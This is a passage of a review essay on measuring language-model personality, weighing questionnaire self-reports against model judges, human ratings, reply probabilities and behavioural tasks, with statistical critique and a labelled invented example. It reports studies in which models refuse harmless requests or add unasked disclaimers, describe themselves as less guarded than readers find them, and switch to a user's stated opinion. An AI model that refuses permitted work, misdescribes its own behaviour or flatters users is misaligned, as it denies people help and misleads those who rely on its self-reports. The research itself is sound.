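| Extraversion | 7.81 | 5.47 | 84% | 72% | .64 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | 5.93 | 4.22 | 69% | 53% | .33 | .32 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.56 | 4.39 | 59% | 53% | .26 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | 1.83 | 5.17 | 59% | 41% | .23 | .17 |
| Openness | 2.90 | 6.30 | 53% | 41% | .22 | Not significant |

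The high and low characters' questionnaire answers differed by four to six standard deviations, so they hardly overlapped. The difference was much less clear in their stories. GPT-4's largest questionnaire gap was for openness, the trait that readers had the most trouble recognising. Readers could barely tell GPT-4's open and closed characters apart, although a researcher who had only the questionnaire would expect them to write very differently.

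Individual readers did worse than the majority. Those who didn't know an AI had written the text were right 68% of the time about extraversion and between 41% and 51% of the time about the other traits. Jiang and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%. But a rating of 3 counted as neutral and matched neither end, so a reader who picked numbers at random would be right only 40% of the time. The individual results for agreeableness and conscientiousness are therefore slightly better than the comparison with 50% suggests.

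Accuracy fell on every trait when readers knew that the author was an AI. Readers may doubt that a program has a personality and so rate more cautiously, which would lower accuracy even though the text is the same. They also found the stories less personal, with an average rating of 3.99 out of 5 instead of 4.32. With only 32 stories, the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. The fall from 84% to 72% for extraversion is a difference of four stories, and an accuracy of 59% has a 95% interval from about 42% to 74%.

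GPT-4 also served as a judge and recognised extraversion in 97% of the stories, well above the human majority. It did no better than the unaware majority on agreeableness and slightly worse on neuroticism. Since GPT-4 also wrote the stories, it may have recognised its own way of portraying an extravert.

Jiang and colleagues also counted words in the full set of stories and compared the results with the student essays that Pennebaker and King collected. In the essays, 36 word categories were linked to openness. GPT-4's stories reproduced 17 of those links, and GPT-3.5's reproduced only two. For conscientiousness, GPT-4's stories reproduced 11 of 31 links and GPT-3.5's reproduced one. GPT-3.5 matched the students better on extraversion, reproducing 16 of 18 links, while GPT-4 reproduced ten.

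Links that a model shows but the students lacked don't lower these counts. Both models used more words about achievement, such as "work" and "better", for conscientious characters, although conscientious students didn't use more of them. The models seem to have written partly from a stereotype of the conscientious person. A questionnaire wouldn't reveal this, because its statements about conscientiousness describe much the same stereotype.

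### Open questions scored by a model

*LMLPA* (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment), published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025, combines a questionnaire with a judge. With advice from five people who work in psychology, the researchers rewrote the 44 statements of the questionnaire used in *PersonaLLM* as open questions about a model's use of language. For example, the statement "I see myself as someone who has few artistic interests" became a question about how far the model shows "a limited range or depth" on artistic topics. The model answers in one sentence, and a second model rates the answer from 1 to 5.

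The format is only partly open, because the prompt requires the answer to contain "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", which resembles a five-point scale in words. The model also describes how it writes instead of writing. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo answered that it often shows a limited range on artistic topics because it feels more comfortable with what it knows. The judge can score that sentence, but the score may be only weakly related to the poem GPT-4-Turbo would write if asked.

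To test the method's reliability, the researchers had three human raters score 44 answers by GPT-4-Turbo. When the same model acted as judge, its scores correlated with the raters' at .83 to .88. Scores from the entailment classifier *bart-large-mnli* correlated at .70 to .81, which is surprisingly high for a classifier never trained on personality. The answers were probably easy to score because each stated how often the model did something the question had already described.

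Reversing the order of the options also affected scores less with the open questions than with the ordinary questionnaire. When GPT-4-Turbo filled in the ordinary questionnaire with the scale reversed, its answers agreed with the originals at a weighted kappa of .40. For the open questions in *LMLPA*, reversing the order of the words offered to the model that answered gave .73, after the researchers corrected one answer that had changed from "never" to "always" without changing its meaning. *LMLPA* also has a figure of .88, but it came from reversing the judge's scale, so it isn't a fair comparison with .40. The .40 and .73 are both imprecise, since there were 44 items.

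For the remaining tests, GPT-4-Turbo answered under 250 assigned profiles, adapted from the design of Serapio-García and colleagues. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to one trait's questions vary together, was between .87 and .94. The profiles raise this figure, because one that says "very cold, very unkind, very uncooperative" lowers all the agreeableness answers together. A high alpha here doesn't show that the answers would be consistent without a profile.

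The analysis also found four groups of questions rather than the five expected from the Big Five. Agreeableness and extraversion were fairly distinct, but the conscientiousness questions were spread over groups dominated by openness, neuroticism and agreeableness. The researchers suggest that several traits share the same language. GPT-4-Turbo or the judge may also have failed to distinguish the traits well, and the same model did both jobs.

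To test validity, the researchers had three models answer under profiles at five levels of each trait. Scores generally rose with the assigned level but did not always match it. Models told to be extremely disagreeable mostly scored 2 or 3 for agreeableness, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's neuroticism score fell to about 2 when its profile called for a 5. The researchers attribute this to safety training that discourages hostile or distressed text. That may be correct, but human readers who don't know the assigned levels would have to check whether the text lacked the trait or the judge missed it.

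The test compares the scores with the assigned levels, not with answers to an ordinary questionnaire under the same profiles. The researchers thought that checking agreement with another test did not apply because theirs was the first questionnaire made for models. They could still have correlated its scores with those from the original 44 statements, which would have shown whether the open questions add anything to a rating scale.

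### How a shared instruction produces agreement

A model's questionnaire answers and writing can receive matching scores only because both follow the same instruction. Suppose the prompt includes "I'm extremely talkative", and the model answers that it talks a lot, then writes a status update about talking all night. Both results come from the prompt and don't reflect how the model usually behaves.

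If two scores are related only through the assigned level, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with that level. For extraversion in GPT-4o, this product is .98 × .83 = .81, and it averages .73 across all four models and five traits in the table. The instruction alone could therefore produce a very high correlation.

The published average of .67 isn't directly comparable with this .73 because it covers all 2,250 profiles, four-fifths of which assigned a trait other than the one being correlated. Those profiles can still move the judge's and questionnaire's scores together. A character who is "extremely depressed" will probably sound less outgoing and also agree less with "I am the life of the party". The biographies can have the same effect, since one includes "depression and anxiety" and another includes "I'm usually very shy".

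The writing prompt strengthened the connection further by requiring every update to "reflect the person's character and description". Serapio-García and colleagues expected that a realistic task would make models less likely to copy the adjectives, but their word clouds suggest that Flan-PaLM copied at least some. "Happy" was among the most frequent words at the lowest level of neuroticism, and "depressed" and "nervous" were at the highest. All three are on the list of adjectives for the profiles. A judge can score such a text from these words alone.

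Copying doesn't explain everything, however. In one update, an extremely introverted character has baked a cake for a friend's birthday and hopes to get out of going to the party, which shows introversion without naming it. The readers in *PersonaLLM* also recognised extraversion in most of the stories that contained no trait words. Their weak results for the other four traits suggest that much less evidence of those traits would remain without the trait words, although the readers had only 32 stories and may have missed cues that a trained classifier would catch.

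### Following an instruction is useful too

A defender of these studies can reply that how well a model keeps up an assigned personality is worth measuring in its own right. A company may need a tutor that is patient in every lesson, and a game studio may need an innkeeper who stays grumpy. If the assigned trait appears both in the questionnaire and in a million status updates, the instruction works across two quite different tasks.

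Instructing a model to adopt a personality doesn't always work. Mistral 7B Instruct's median extraversion score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10 between the lowest and highest assigned levels, so the instruction barely worked even on the questionnaire. But in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García warns that models can reliably change the personality they mimic depending on the user, which raises concerns about safety and regulation.

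This is a good argument for assigning personalities but a weaker one for using the questionnaire, because whoever assigns a trait already knows its level. In the four models, the assigned level correlated with the judge's score at .77 on average, so it predicts the writing well without any questionnaire answers. The questionnaire would be useful if it predicted differences in the writing that the assigned level does not.

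A reply written under an assigned personality is good evidence that GPT-4o can write like an extravert when told to. It doesn't show that the model's questionnaire answers indicate how extraverted its writing normally is, because the instruction has replaced whatever manner the model normally has.

### How to separate the explanations

The cheapest test needs no new text. Within the 450 profiles that assign extraversion, a researcher can calculate the correlation between questionnaire and judge that remains after removing the effect of the assigned level. If *r* is the observed correlation, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of the questionnaire and the judge with the level, this partial correlation is

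(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

For GPT-4o, *a* is .98 and *b* is .83. If *r* were .81, the partial correlation would be about zero, and the questionnaire would not help predict the text once the assigned level was known. If *r* were .85, the partial correlation would be about .33, so characters with the same assigned level but higher questionnaire scores would also write somewhat more extraverted text. The biographies could still explain this relationship, so the researcher should drop those that describe a temperament and repeat the calculation.

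The effect of trait words on the judge's score needs a separate test. The researcher can mask the trait adjectives and closely related words, such as "talk" and "depression", in the generated text and score it again, using randomly masked words as a control. Saeteros and colleagues did this with forum posts.

A stricter version keeps the trait words out of the instruction. Instead of "extremely conscientious", the profile can say "You lay out your clothes the night before and have never missed a train." The model then has to infer the trait before it can rate an unrelated statement about paying bills. An even better version puts the adjectives before the questionnaire and the description of behaviour before the writing task, so that the two outputs can't copy the same wording. A high correlation would then show that the model connects the two descriptions of the trait and isn't only repeating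 words from its instructions.

The writing task can also be less closely related to personality, such as a recipe, a bug report or a reply to a customer. The prompt shouldn't ask for the character to show, whereas asking for a Facebook update "as this person" is practically a request to display the trait. If a model assigned low conscientiousness leaves an ingredient out of the recipe, the assignment has affected how it works and not just how it describes itself. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) went further in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, assigning Big Five traits to models and then testing their capability and safety. Writing tasks like the recipe leave fewer signs of personality for a judge to find, so they need more texts per profile, and a weak correlation may only mean that the task gave the trait no chance to appear.

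## Comparing judge and questionnaire when no personality is assigned

When a prompt tells a model to be talkative, its questionnaire answers and its writing can agree because both follow the prompt. Without an assigned personality, any agreement has to come from the model's own habits. Researchers who made the comparison this way found very little agreement. How much this counts against questionnaires depends on the measures they were compared with, which have problems too.

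The most direct test would give a few dozen uninstructed models a questionnaire, have them continue neutral openings, and score the continuations with a trained classifier. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) comes close. It used a Big Five questionnaire and a classifier trained on the student essays that Pennebaker and King collected, but it deliberately steered the models towards particular traits. The classifier labelled 60.8% of the test essays correctly, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .33 with self-report if the labels come from a median split. Studies of uninstructed models have used human readers, model judges, the probabilities of ready-made replies, and behavioural tasks rather than a trained classifier.

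### A questionnaire written for models

A Big Five questionnaire might fail to predict a model's behaviour only because its traits describe people. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer". The other 60 each described a situation and offered four responses.

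The 25 models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-OSS 120B; Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Gemma 3 27B; DeepSeek V3.2 and R1; and one model from each of 13 other developers (Jamba Large 1.7, Qwen 3.5, Nova 2 Pro, Command A, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4, MiniMax M2.5, Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Grok 4.20 Beta, MiMo-V2-Pro and GLM-5). Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

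Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose scores rise and fall together, and kept 100 statements in five groups. The groups are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence), and verbosity (a habit of adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

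The questionnaire does very well on the usual internal checks of reliability. Cronbach's alpha is at least .93 for every group, and scores from the first 15 runs correlate at .965 or higher with scores from the last 15.

The models replied to 20 casual messages, five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. In one message the user asks when the Roman empire fell, in another the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in a third the user wants a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. In total, 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every reply except those by models from their own developer. People and judges rated the replies on the same five statements, one per group. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked."

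### What the self-reports predicted

The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column estimates what the correlation between self-report and people's ratings would be if neither contained random error.

| Group | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
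| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | – |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the replies do differ in ways that readers notice. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly correlated with people's ratings, averaging .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18).

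Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Contreras suggests that training emphasizes caution more than length, so models learn to describe themselves as careful whether or not they are.

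Verbosity looks like an exception, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval runs from −.18 to .70, and the result depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as by far the least wordy model and was also rated least wordy by people. Contreras's standardised scores for each model give a correlation of about .35 with GPT-5.4 Nano and .11 without it. One might still expect agreement on verbosity, because people's self-descriptions also match other people's impressions best for traits that are easy to observe and not especially flattering or embarrassing.

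Word counts also cast doubt on the self-reported verbosity scores, which correlated at only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. The scores correlated slightly better (.35) with how often the models offered further help, which several of the questionnaire's statements describe.

### Why the questionnaire may have failed

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report, since the questionnaire's traits didn't come from human psychology. The list of statements suggests another explanation. Agreeing with any statement that survived the selection raises the score if the trait is guardedness, boldness or verbosity, and lowers it if the trait is responsiveness or deference. A model that answered 5 to everything would therefore score 5 on the first three traits and 1 on the other two.

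Some of the statements contradict each other. A model gains boldness points for agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification, and also for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. It gains responsiveness points for denying that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also for denying that it follows them exactly. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing would explain these combinations better than boldness or responsiveness would.

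The tendency to agree probably isn't the whole explanation. It would make all five scores strongly correlated, but only three of the ten pairs are, although all three correlations have the expected sign. Contreras acknowledges that this tendency may have inflated the internal consistency. If it also produced much of the difference between models, the study is good evidence against this questionnaire but weaker evidence against asking models about themselves in general.

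An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it had failed to reverse the scoring of some statements. Correcting this mistake removed the correlation.

The 60 items with four responses give a separate reason to distrust the scores. On matching topics, the models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rated statements (average correlation −.07), so the two questionnaires disagreed even without comparing either to the models' replies.

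The behavioural data are also limited, because most of the 20 messages, such as those about crocodiles and alligators, gave a model no reason to be cautious. On the four messages meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation with people's ratings rose from −.14 to .35. Each model had only six to nine ratings on those messages, and the 95% interval still includes zero, so the study should be repeated with more suitable messages before the increase is treated as a finding.

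### The warning about model judges

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with ratings from people who read the same kind of replies. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire works, while one who used only human readers would have concluded that it doesn't.

A likely cause is that the models and the judges learned the same idea of a good assistant. If training teaches one model to describe itself as attentive and another to give high marks to replies that sound attentive, the self-report and the judge will agree even if readers find the replies generic. Adding more judges doesn't help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. Excluding judges from the same developer as the model doesn't help either if all developers train towards a similar ideal.

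The correlation between self-report and judges rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features don't explain the agreement. Length did affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

The statistical evidence is only suggestive. If self-report, people and judges all reflected one shared quality plus unrelated errors, the correlation between self-report and people should be at least .53 × .59, or .31. The observed correlation is .18, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance. A direct test of .53 against .18 gives a *p*-value of .04, which would not be significant after correction for testing five groups.

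The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The standardised responsiveness scores listed for each model correlate at about .24 with both judges and people, which would leave no gap. Someone should recompute the result from the released data before relying on it. The risk is plausible either way, and blind human ratings can detect it.

### The probability of a ready-made reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Woojung Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) does not use a judge, arguing that labelling free text for traits is too error-prone. Instead, it measures how likely a model is to produce replies whose link to a trait had already been tested on people.

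The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset that pairs each of 104 real messages with five possible replies. The messages come from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. In the validation study, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires on the Big Five and on values. Each reply received about 46 ratings. A reply counts as expressing a trait if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's scores on that trait.

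A model's score for a trait *c* is

score(*c*) = 1/|*S*(*c*)| × Σₛ [ 1/|*R*(*c*, *s*)| × Σᵣ log *P*(*r* | *s*) ].

Here *S*(*c*) is the set of messages with at least one reply linked to the trait, *R*(*c*, *s*) is the set of linked replies to message *s*, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the model would answer *s* with exactly reply *r*. The researchers average the log-probabilities of the linked replies to each message, then average the results over messages. Suppose one message has two agreeable replies with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one agreeable reply with −180. The averages are −160 and −180, so the agreeableness score is −170.

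The eight models were Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), Qwen 3 (30B and 235B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). Each model also took a 44-statement and a 10-statement Big Five questionnaire, with the answer options in both orders. For each model, Woojung Song and colleagues ranked the five traits by each method and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

| Model | The two questionnaires | Replies and 44 statements | Replies and 10 statements |
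|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .70 | −.50 | −.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | .30 | .30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .90 | .20 | .10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .67 | .60 | .36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .70 | .90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .92 | .41 | .67 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .21 | .90 | .05 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .89 | −.50 | −.67 |
| Average | .77 | .26 | .11 |

The trait rankings from the two questionnaires correlated much better with each other than with the ranking from the replies. But with only five traits to rank, one misplaced trait can change the correlation greatly. All eight models scored lowest on neuroticism on the 44 statements. Six also scored lowest on it in their replies, but it ranked highest for Qwen 3 30B and second highest for Gemma 3 27B, the two models with negative correlations. Without those two, the average correlation with the 44 statements would be .52 instead of .26. The neuroticism score is based on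 replies to only five messages, compared with 53 for agreeableness, so a large part of the disagreement depends on very little data.

Reply length can also distort the scores. If a model gives every word fragment a probability of .2, a reply of 100 fragments has a log-probability of −161, and one of 120 fragments has −193. A trait will look weak if the replies linked to it are long. Woojung Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per fragment. Agreement for the Big Five was still low, at .17 and .14, but average agreement for the values questionnaires fell from about .3 to slightly below zero. The gap remains under both kinds of scoring, but the profile from the replies depends on which one the researcher chooses.

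A more basic limit is that a model may assign a fairly high probability to a fixed reply and still never write anything like it. The researchers compared the five fixed replies to each message with ten that the model wrote itself. For both Gemma models, all ten of the model's own replies were usually more probable than any of the five. The scores for those models are therefore based on a choice among replies they would seldom write.

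### Recognising what a statement measures

Questionnaire answers also group by trait much more clearly than the reply probabilities do. Across the 44 statements, the trait a statement belongs to explained on average 49.2% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% expected from random grouping. For the reply probabilities, trait explained no more of the variation than random grouping would.

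Woojung Song and colleagues suspected that models give orderly questionnaire answers because they recognise what each statement is about, rather than because they have stable traits. "Has a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, so a model that has learned to describe itself as agreeable can give the matching answer every time. It has no such hint when it replies to someone deciding whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing.

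To test this, they showed seven of the models each statement or reply alongside a definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the text measured that trait or value. The average F1 score was .83 for the longer Big Five questionnaire and .80 for the shorter one, but only .09 for the replies.

The contrast is real, but the two tasks weren't equally hard. Answering "yes" every time would score about .33 on the longer questionnaire and at most about .12 on the replies, because a much smaller share of the reply pairings is correct. The prompt for replies was also stricter, requiring that the text *primarily* measure the trait. Some of the answers counted as correct are probably wrong too, because they rest on chance correlations that a model can't recognise. With 46 raters per reply, about 56 of the 2,600 pairings of a reply with a Big Five trait would correlate at .30 or more by chance alone,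 and the dataset has 228 such pairings.

The second test is more convincing because it changes the statements. The researchers rewrote them to describe behaviour without naming the trait, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation in the answers explained by trait fell from 49.2% to 24.1%, and it fell for all eight models. But average agreement between the questionnaire and the replies rose from .26 to .46, which suggests that removing the trait names made the questionnaire better at predicting which replies a model favours.

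A specific behaviour is also a weaker sign of a trait than the trait word itself. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so people's answers might become less orderly too. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop is unique to models.

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of four of the models gives further evidence that models learn how to answer questionnaires. After tuning, questionnaire scores for agreeableness and two prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five. Training changed which replies the models favoured in a similar way across models, but these changes did not match the changes in questionnaire scores.

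### Questionnaires and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* compared questionnaires with models' behavior in tasks from experimental psychology. It tested 12 instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, 3 8B, 3.3 70B and 3.1 405B; Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 7B and 72B; Qwen 3 235B; Mistral 7B; OLMo 2 7B; Claude 3.7 Sonnet; and GPT-4o. One task measured risk-taking by having a model choose how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Another had the model answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again with a user's contrary opinion included, to measure whether it switched to the user's position. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

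Research on people supplied the expected links, such as extraverts taking more risks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did better, with 64% of links in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 3 235B, the only one of the three clearly above chance.

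The figures for individual models are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers analysed each model separately, across runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random sampling. They adjusted for prompt and temperature, which leaves mostly random differences between conversations. A model that was always very agreeable and always gave in to users would show no link between agreeableness and giving in, because neither would vary. Comparing many models would better test whether agreeable models give in more.

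### Three different questions

The studies agree that a model can answer a questionnaire very consistently without those answers predicting much else. But a correlation of .09 in one study and .26 in another don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Comparison measure | What varies in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Ratings of free replies | Models, for one trait at a time |
| Woojung Song and colleagues | Probabilities of fixed replies | Traits, for one model at a time |
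| *The Personality Illusion* | Behaviour in tasks | Mostly repeated runs of one model |

A questionnaire can rank models correctly on a trait but wrongly rank the traits within each model. Suppose every model's questionnaire score for agreeableness is one point too high. The models would still be ranked correctly on agreeableness, but it might wrongly appear to be each model's strongest trait. For someone choosing between two chatbots, the ranking of models matters more.

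### Is the comparison measure valid?

When the classifier and the questionnaire disagree, the classifier may be wrong. Human data are the best way to check this, because a classifier that fails to match people's questionnaire answers can't be expected to match a model's.

The data behind Value Portrait partly support the defence. Woojung Song and colleagues used some of the participants to decide which replies express which trait, then tested the links on the others. Those others identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, and the result was very unlikely to be chance. But the relationship was tiny for the Big Five. The partial correlation was .034, which means the match explained about a tenth of one percent of the remaining variation in ratings. The partial correlation for values was .060.

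Those figures describe single ratings, which are very noisy, while a model's profile averages over many replies. The researchers advise against comparing the sizes directly. Still, the data show only that the replies are related to people's traits, not that they measure those traits well.

The researchers found no significant structure when they grouped the models' reply probabilities by Big Five trait. They found none in people's average ratings of the replies either, although those ratings did show significant structure for values. The result for the models is therefore no evidence that they lack stable traits.

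Text-based judges also agree only modestly with self-reports when they rate people. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4's ratings of people's writing correlated at roughly .25 to .40 with the writers' self-reports. By that standard, an average agreement of .26 would not look like a failure, although it compares traits within a model instead of people on one trait.

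The defence is weaker against Contreras. People and judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so their ratings can't be mostly noise, and the upper limit for the average correlation with self-report, .18, is still below the human range. A defender could more plausibly blame the questionnaire's one-directional scoring. A questionnaire might work better if agreement raised a trait's score on some items and lowered it on others. Testing this would take more models, since Contreras estimates that reliably detecting even a true correlation of .40 requires about 50.

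## Finding out why the two results differ

In this invented example, a researcher has tested 25 chat models, and one of them, Larch, has two conflicting profiles. Larch and 200 people each continued the same 40 openings and filled in the same Big Five questionnaire. The table shows how many standard deviations Larch's scores are from the people's averages.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Judge |
|---|---|---|
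| Openness | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Extraversion | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Agreeableness | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Neuroticism | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The two results conflict most clearly on agreeableness. Larch rates itself as more agreeable than about 84% of people, but the judge scores its writing as less agreeable than about 69% of people's writing.

### Three questions about agreement

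"Do the two measures agree?" can mean three things:

- **Do they rank models alike?** The researcher takes one trait and correlates the two scores across all 25 models. For agreeableness, the result is .05.
- **Do they rank traits alike within one model?** For Larch, the two orders of the five traits have a rank correlation of .5.
- **Do they respond alike to an instruction?** When the researcher tells Larch to be very agreeable instead of very disagreeable, its questionnaire score rises from 1.4 to 4.8 out of 5, and its judge score rises from −1.2 to +0.9.

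The answers are "apparently not", "perhaps" and "yes". These are consistent, because Larch can follow an instruction in both tasks even if its usual questionnaire answers are unrelated to its usual writing.

Even when an instruction changes how a model describes itself, its behaviour doesn't always change to match. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models 30 personas. The personas mostly made the models' self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. But when a model's self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour in a separate conversation, they still failed to do so after it was given personas.

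Two measures can also rank respondents similarly while one gives higher scores than the other. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Each character rated statements about itself and answered open questions, and a judge scored the answers. Across the characters, the two sets of scores correlated at .71 on average. A stricter statistic, which also falls when the scores differ in level or spread, was only .59.

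### How measurement error lowers a correlation

Suppose the judge's scores correlate at .4 with the models' real agreeableness, and the questionnaire's scores correlate with it at .8. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the measures should correlate with each other at .4 × .8 = .32, because they have only the trait in common.

A judge this weak is realistic. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, the language models' ratings correlated at .29 with users' self-reports. If those self-reports correlated at .8 with the trait, the ratings correlated with the trait at .29 / .8, or about .36.

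With 25 models, the correlation can vary a lot by chance. The 95% interval around .32 runs from −.09 to .63. To calculate it, the researcher converts .32 with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives 0.332, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(25 − 3) = 0.418, and converts both results back. If the true correlation is .32, about one study in seven of this size will find a value below .10. A weak judge alone can therefore produce a near-zero result, even when the questionnaire is good.

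The correlation of .05 for Larch's group has an interval from −.35 to .44, so it is compatible with both .32 and no relationship. Detecting a correlation of .32 with 80% power would take about 75 models. Even that may be too few, because models from the same developer share training data and so aren't fully independent.

The standard correction for random error, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That square root is the ceiling that random error sets on the observed correlation. In Contreras's study, it ranged from .55 to .78 across traits. Unreliable ratings could therefore explain much of the shortfall for verbosity, but not the correlation of −.14 for guardedness, the trait with the highest ceiling.

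Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction doesn't improve either measure and that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests. The correction also removes only random error, not a consistent mistake such as reading politeness as agreeableness.

### How a wide spread raises it

The opposite error is to attribute agreement to the measures when it comes from the choice of models tested. If the trait has a variance of 1 across models and each measure adds independent error with a variance of 1, the correlation between the measures is the shared variance divided by the total, 1 / (1 + 1) = .5.

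Now the researcher assigns personalities that triple the trait's standard deviation across the models. The trait's variance becomes 9, the error variance stays at 1, and the correlation rises to 9 / (9 + 1) = .9, although neither measure has improved. If the models instead differ only half as much as at first, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = .2. Chat models with similar training may well differ this little.

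In this simple calculation, making the trait's spread 1.8 times as wide as it is among people is enough to raise the correlation from .38, the human figure, to the .67 that Serapio-García and colleagues found under assigned personalities.

### Why five traits are too few to rank

The rank correlation for five traits is 1 − *D*/20, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each trait's two ranks. Five traits can be ranked in 120 orders. One order matches perfectly, and four others differ only by a swap of two neighbouring traits, which makes *D* equal to 2 and the correlation .9. A random order therefore has a 4.2% chance (5 in 120) of reaching at least .9. Larch's .5 is even weaker evidence of agreement, because a random order has a 22.5% chance (27 in 120) of doing at least as well.

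The more models a researcher tests, the more likely one of them is to match by luck. With eight models, there is a 29% chance that at least one reaches .9 by luck. In Woojung Song and colleagues' comparison of reply probabilities with the 44-statement questionnaire, one of the eight models reached .9.

Chance agreement is higher still if nearly all chat models have a similar profile. If both measures always put neuroticism last, for example, only 24 orders of the other four traits remain, and four of them (17%) reach .9. To check whether a match is specific to Larch, the researcher can compare its questionnaire profile with the judge profiles of the other 24 models. If the other models' profiles fit as well as Larch's own, the match reflects only what chat models have in common. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check and found that a character's behaviour fitted its own self-report better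 than any other character's.

### Measuring several traits by several methods

A single correlation between the judge's scores and the questionnaire's can't show whether a score reflects the trait or the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the resulting scores with one another.

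Data from 1934 on schoolchildren show why this matters. Pupils rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Their ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, which suggests that they had mostly recorded one general impression. Peer ratings and word-association tests of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16.

Here, each language model takes the place of a pupil. The table shows invented correlations across 100 models with no assigned personality. The methods are a questionnaire, a trained classifier that scores continuations, and human readers who rate replies to users. The readers and the classifier score different texts, because otherwise the same openings would influence both sets of scores. Correlations between two methods' measurements of the same trait are in bold, and reliabilities are in brackets.

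| | Questionnaire: agreeable | Questionnaire: conscientious | Judge: agreeable | Judge: conscientious | Readers: agreeable | Readers: conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: agreeable | (.93) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: conscientious | .70 | (.92) | | | | |
| Judge: agreeable | **.10** | .09 | (.80) | | | |
| Judge: conscientious | .12 | **.08** | .40 | (.75) | | |
| Readers: agreeable | **.12** | .11 | **.45** | .18 | (.70) | |
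| Readers: conscientious | .10 | **.15** | .20 | **.30** | .25 | (.65) |

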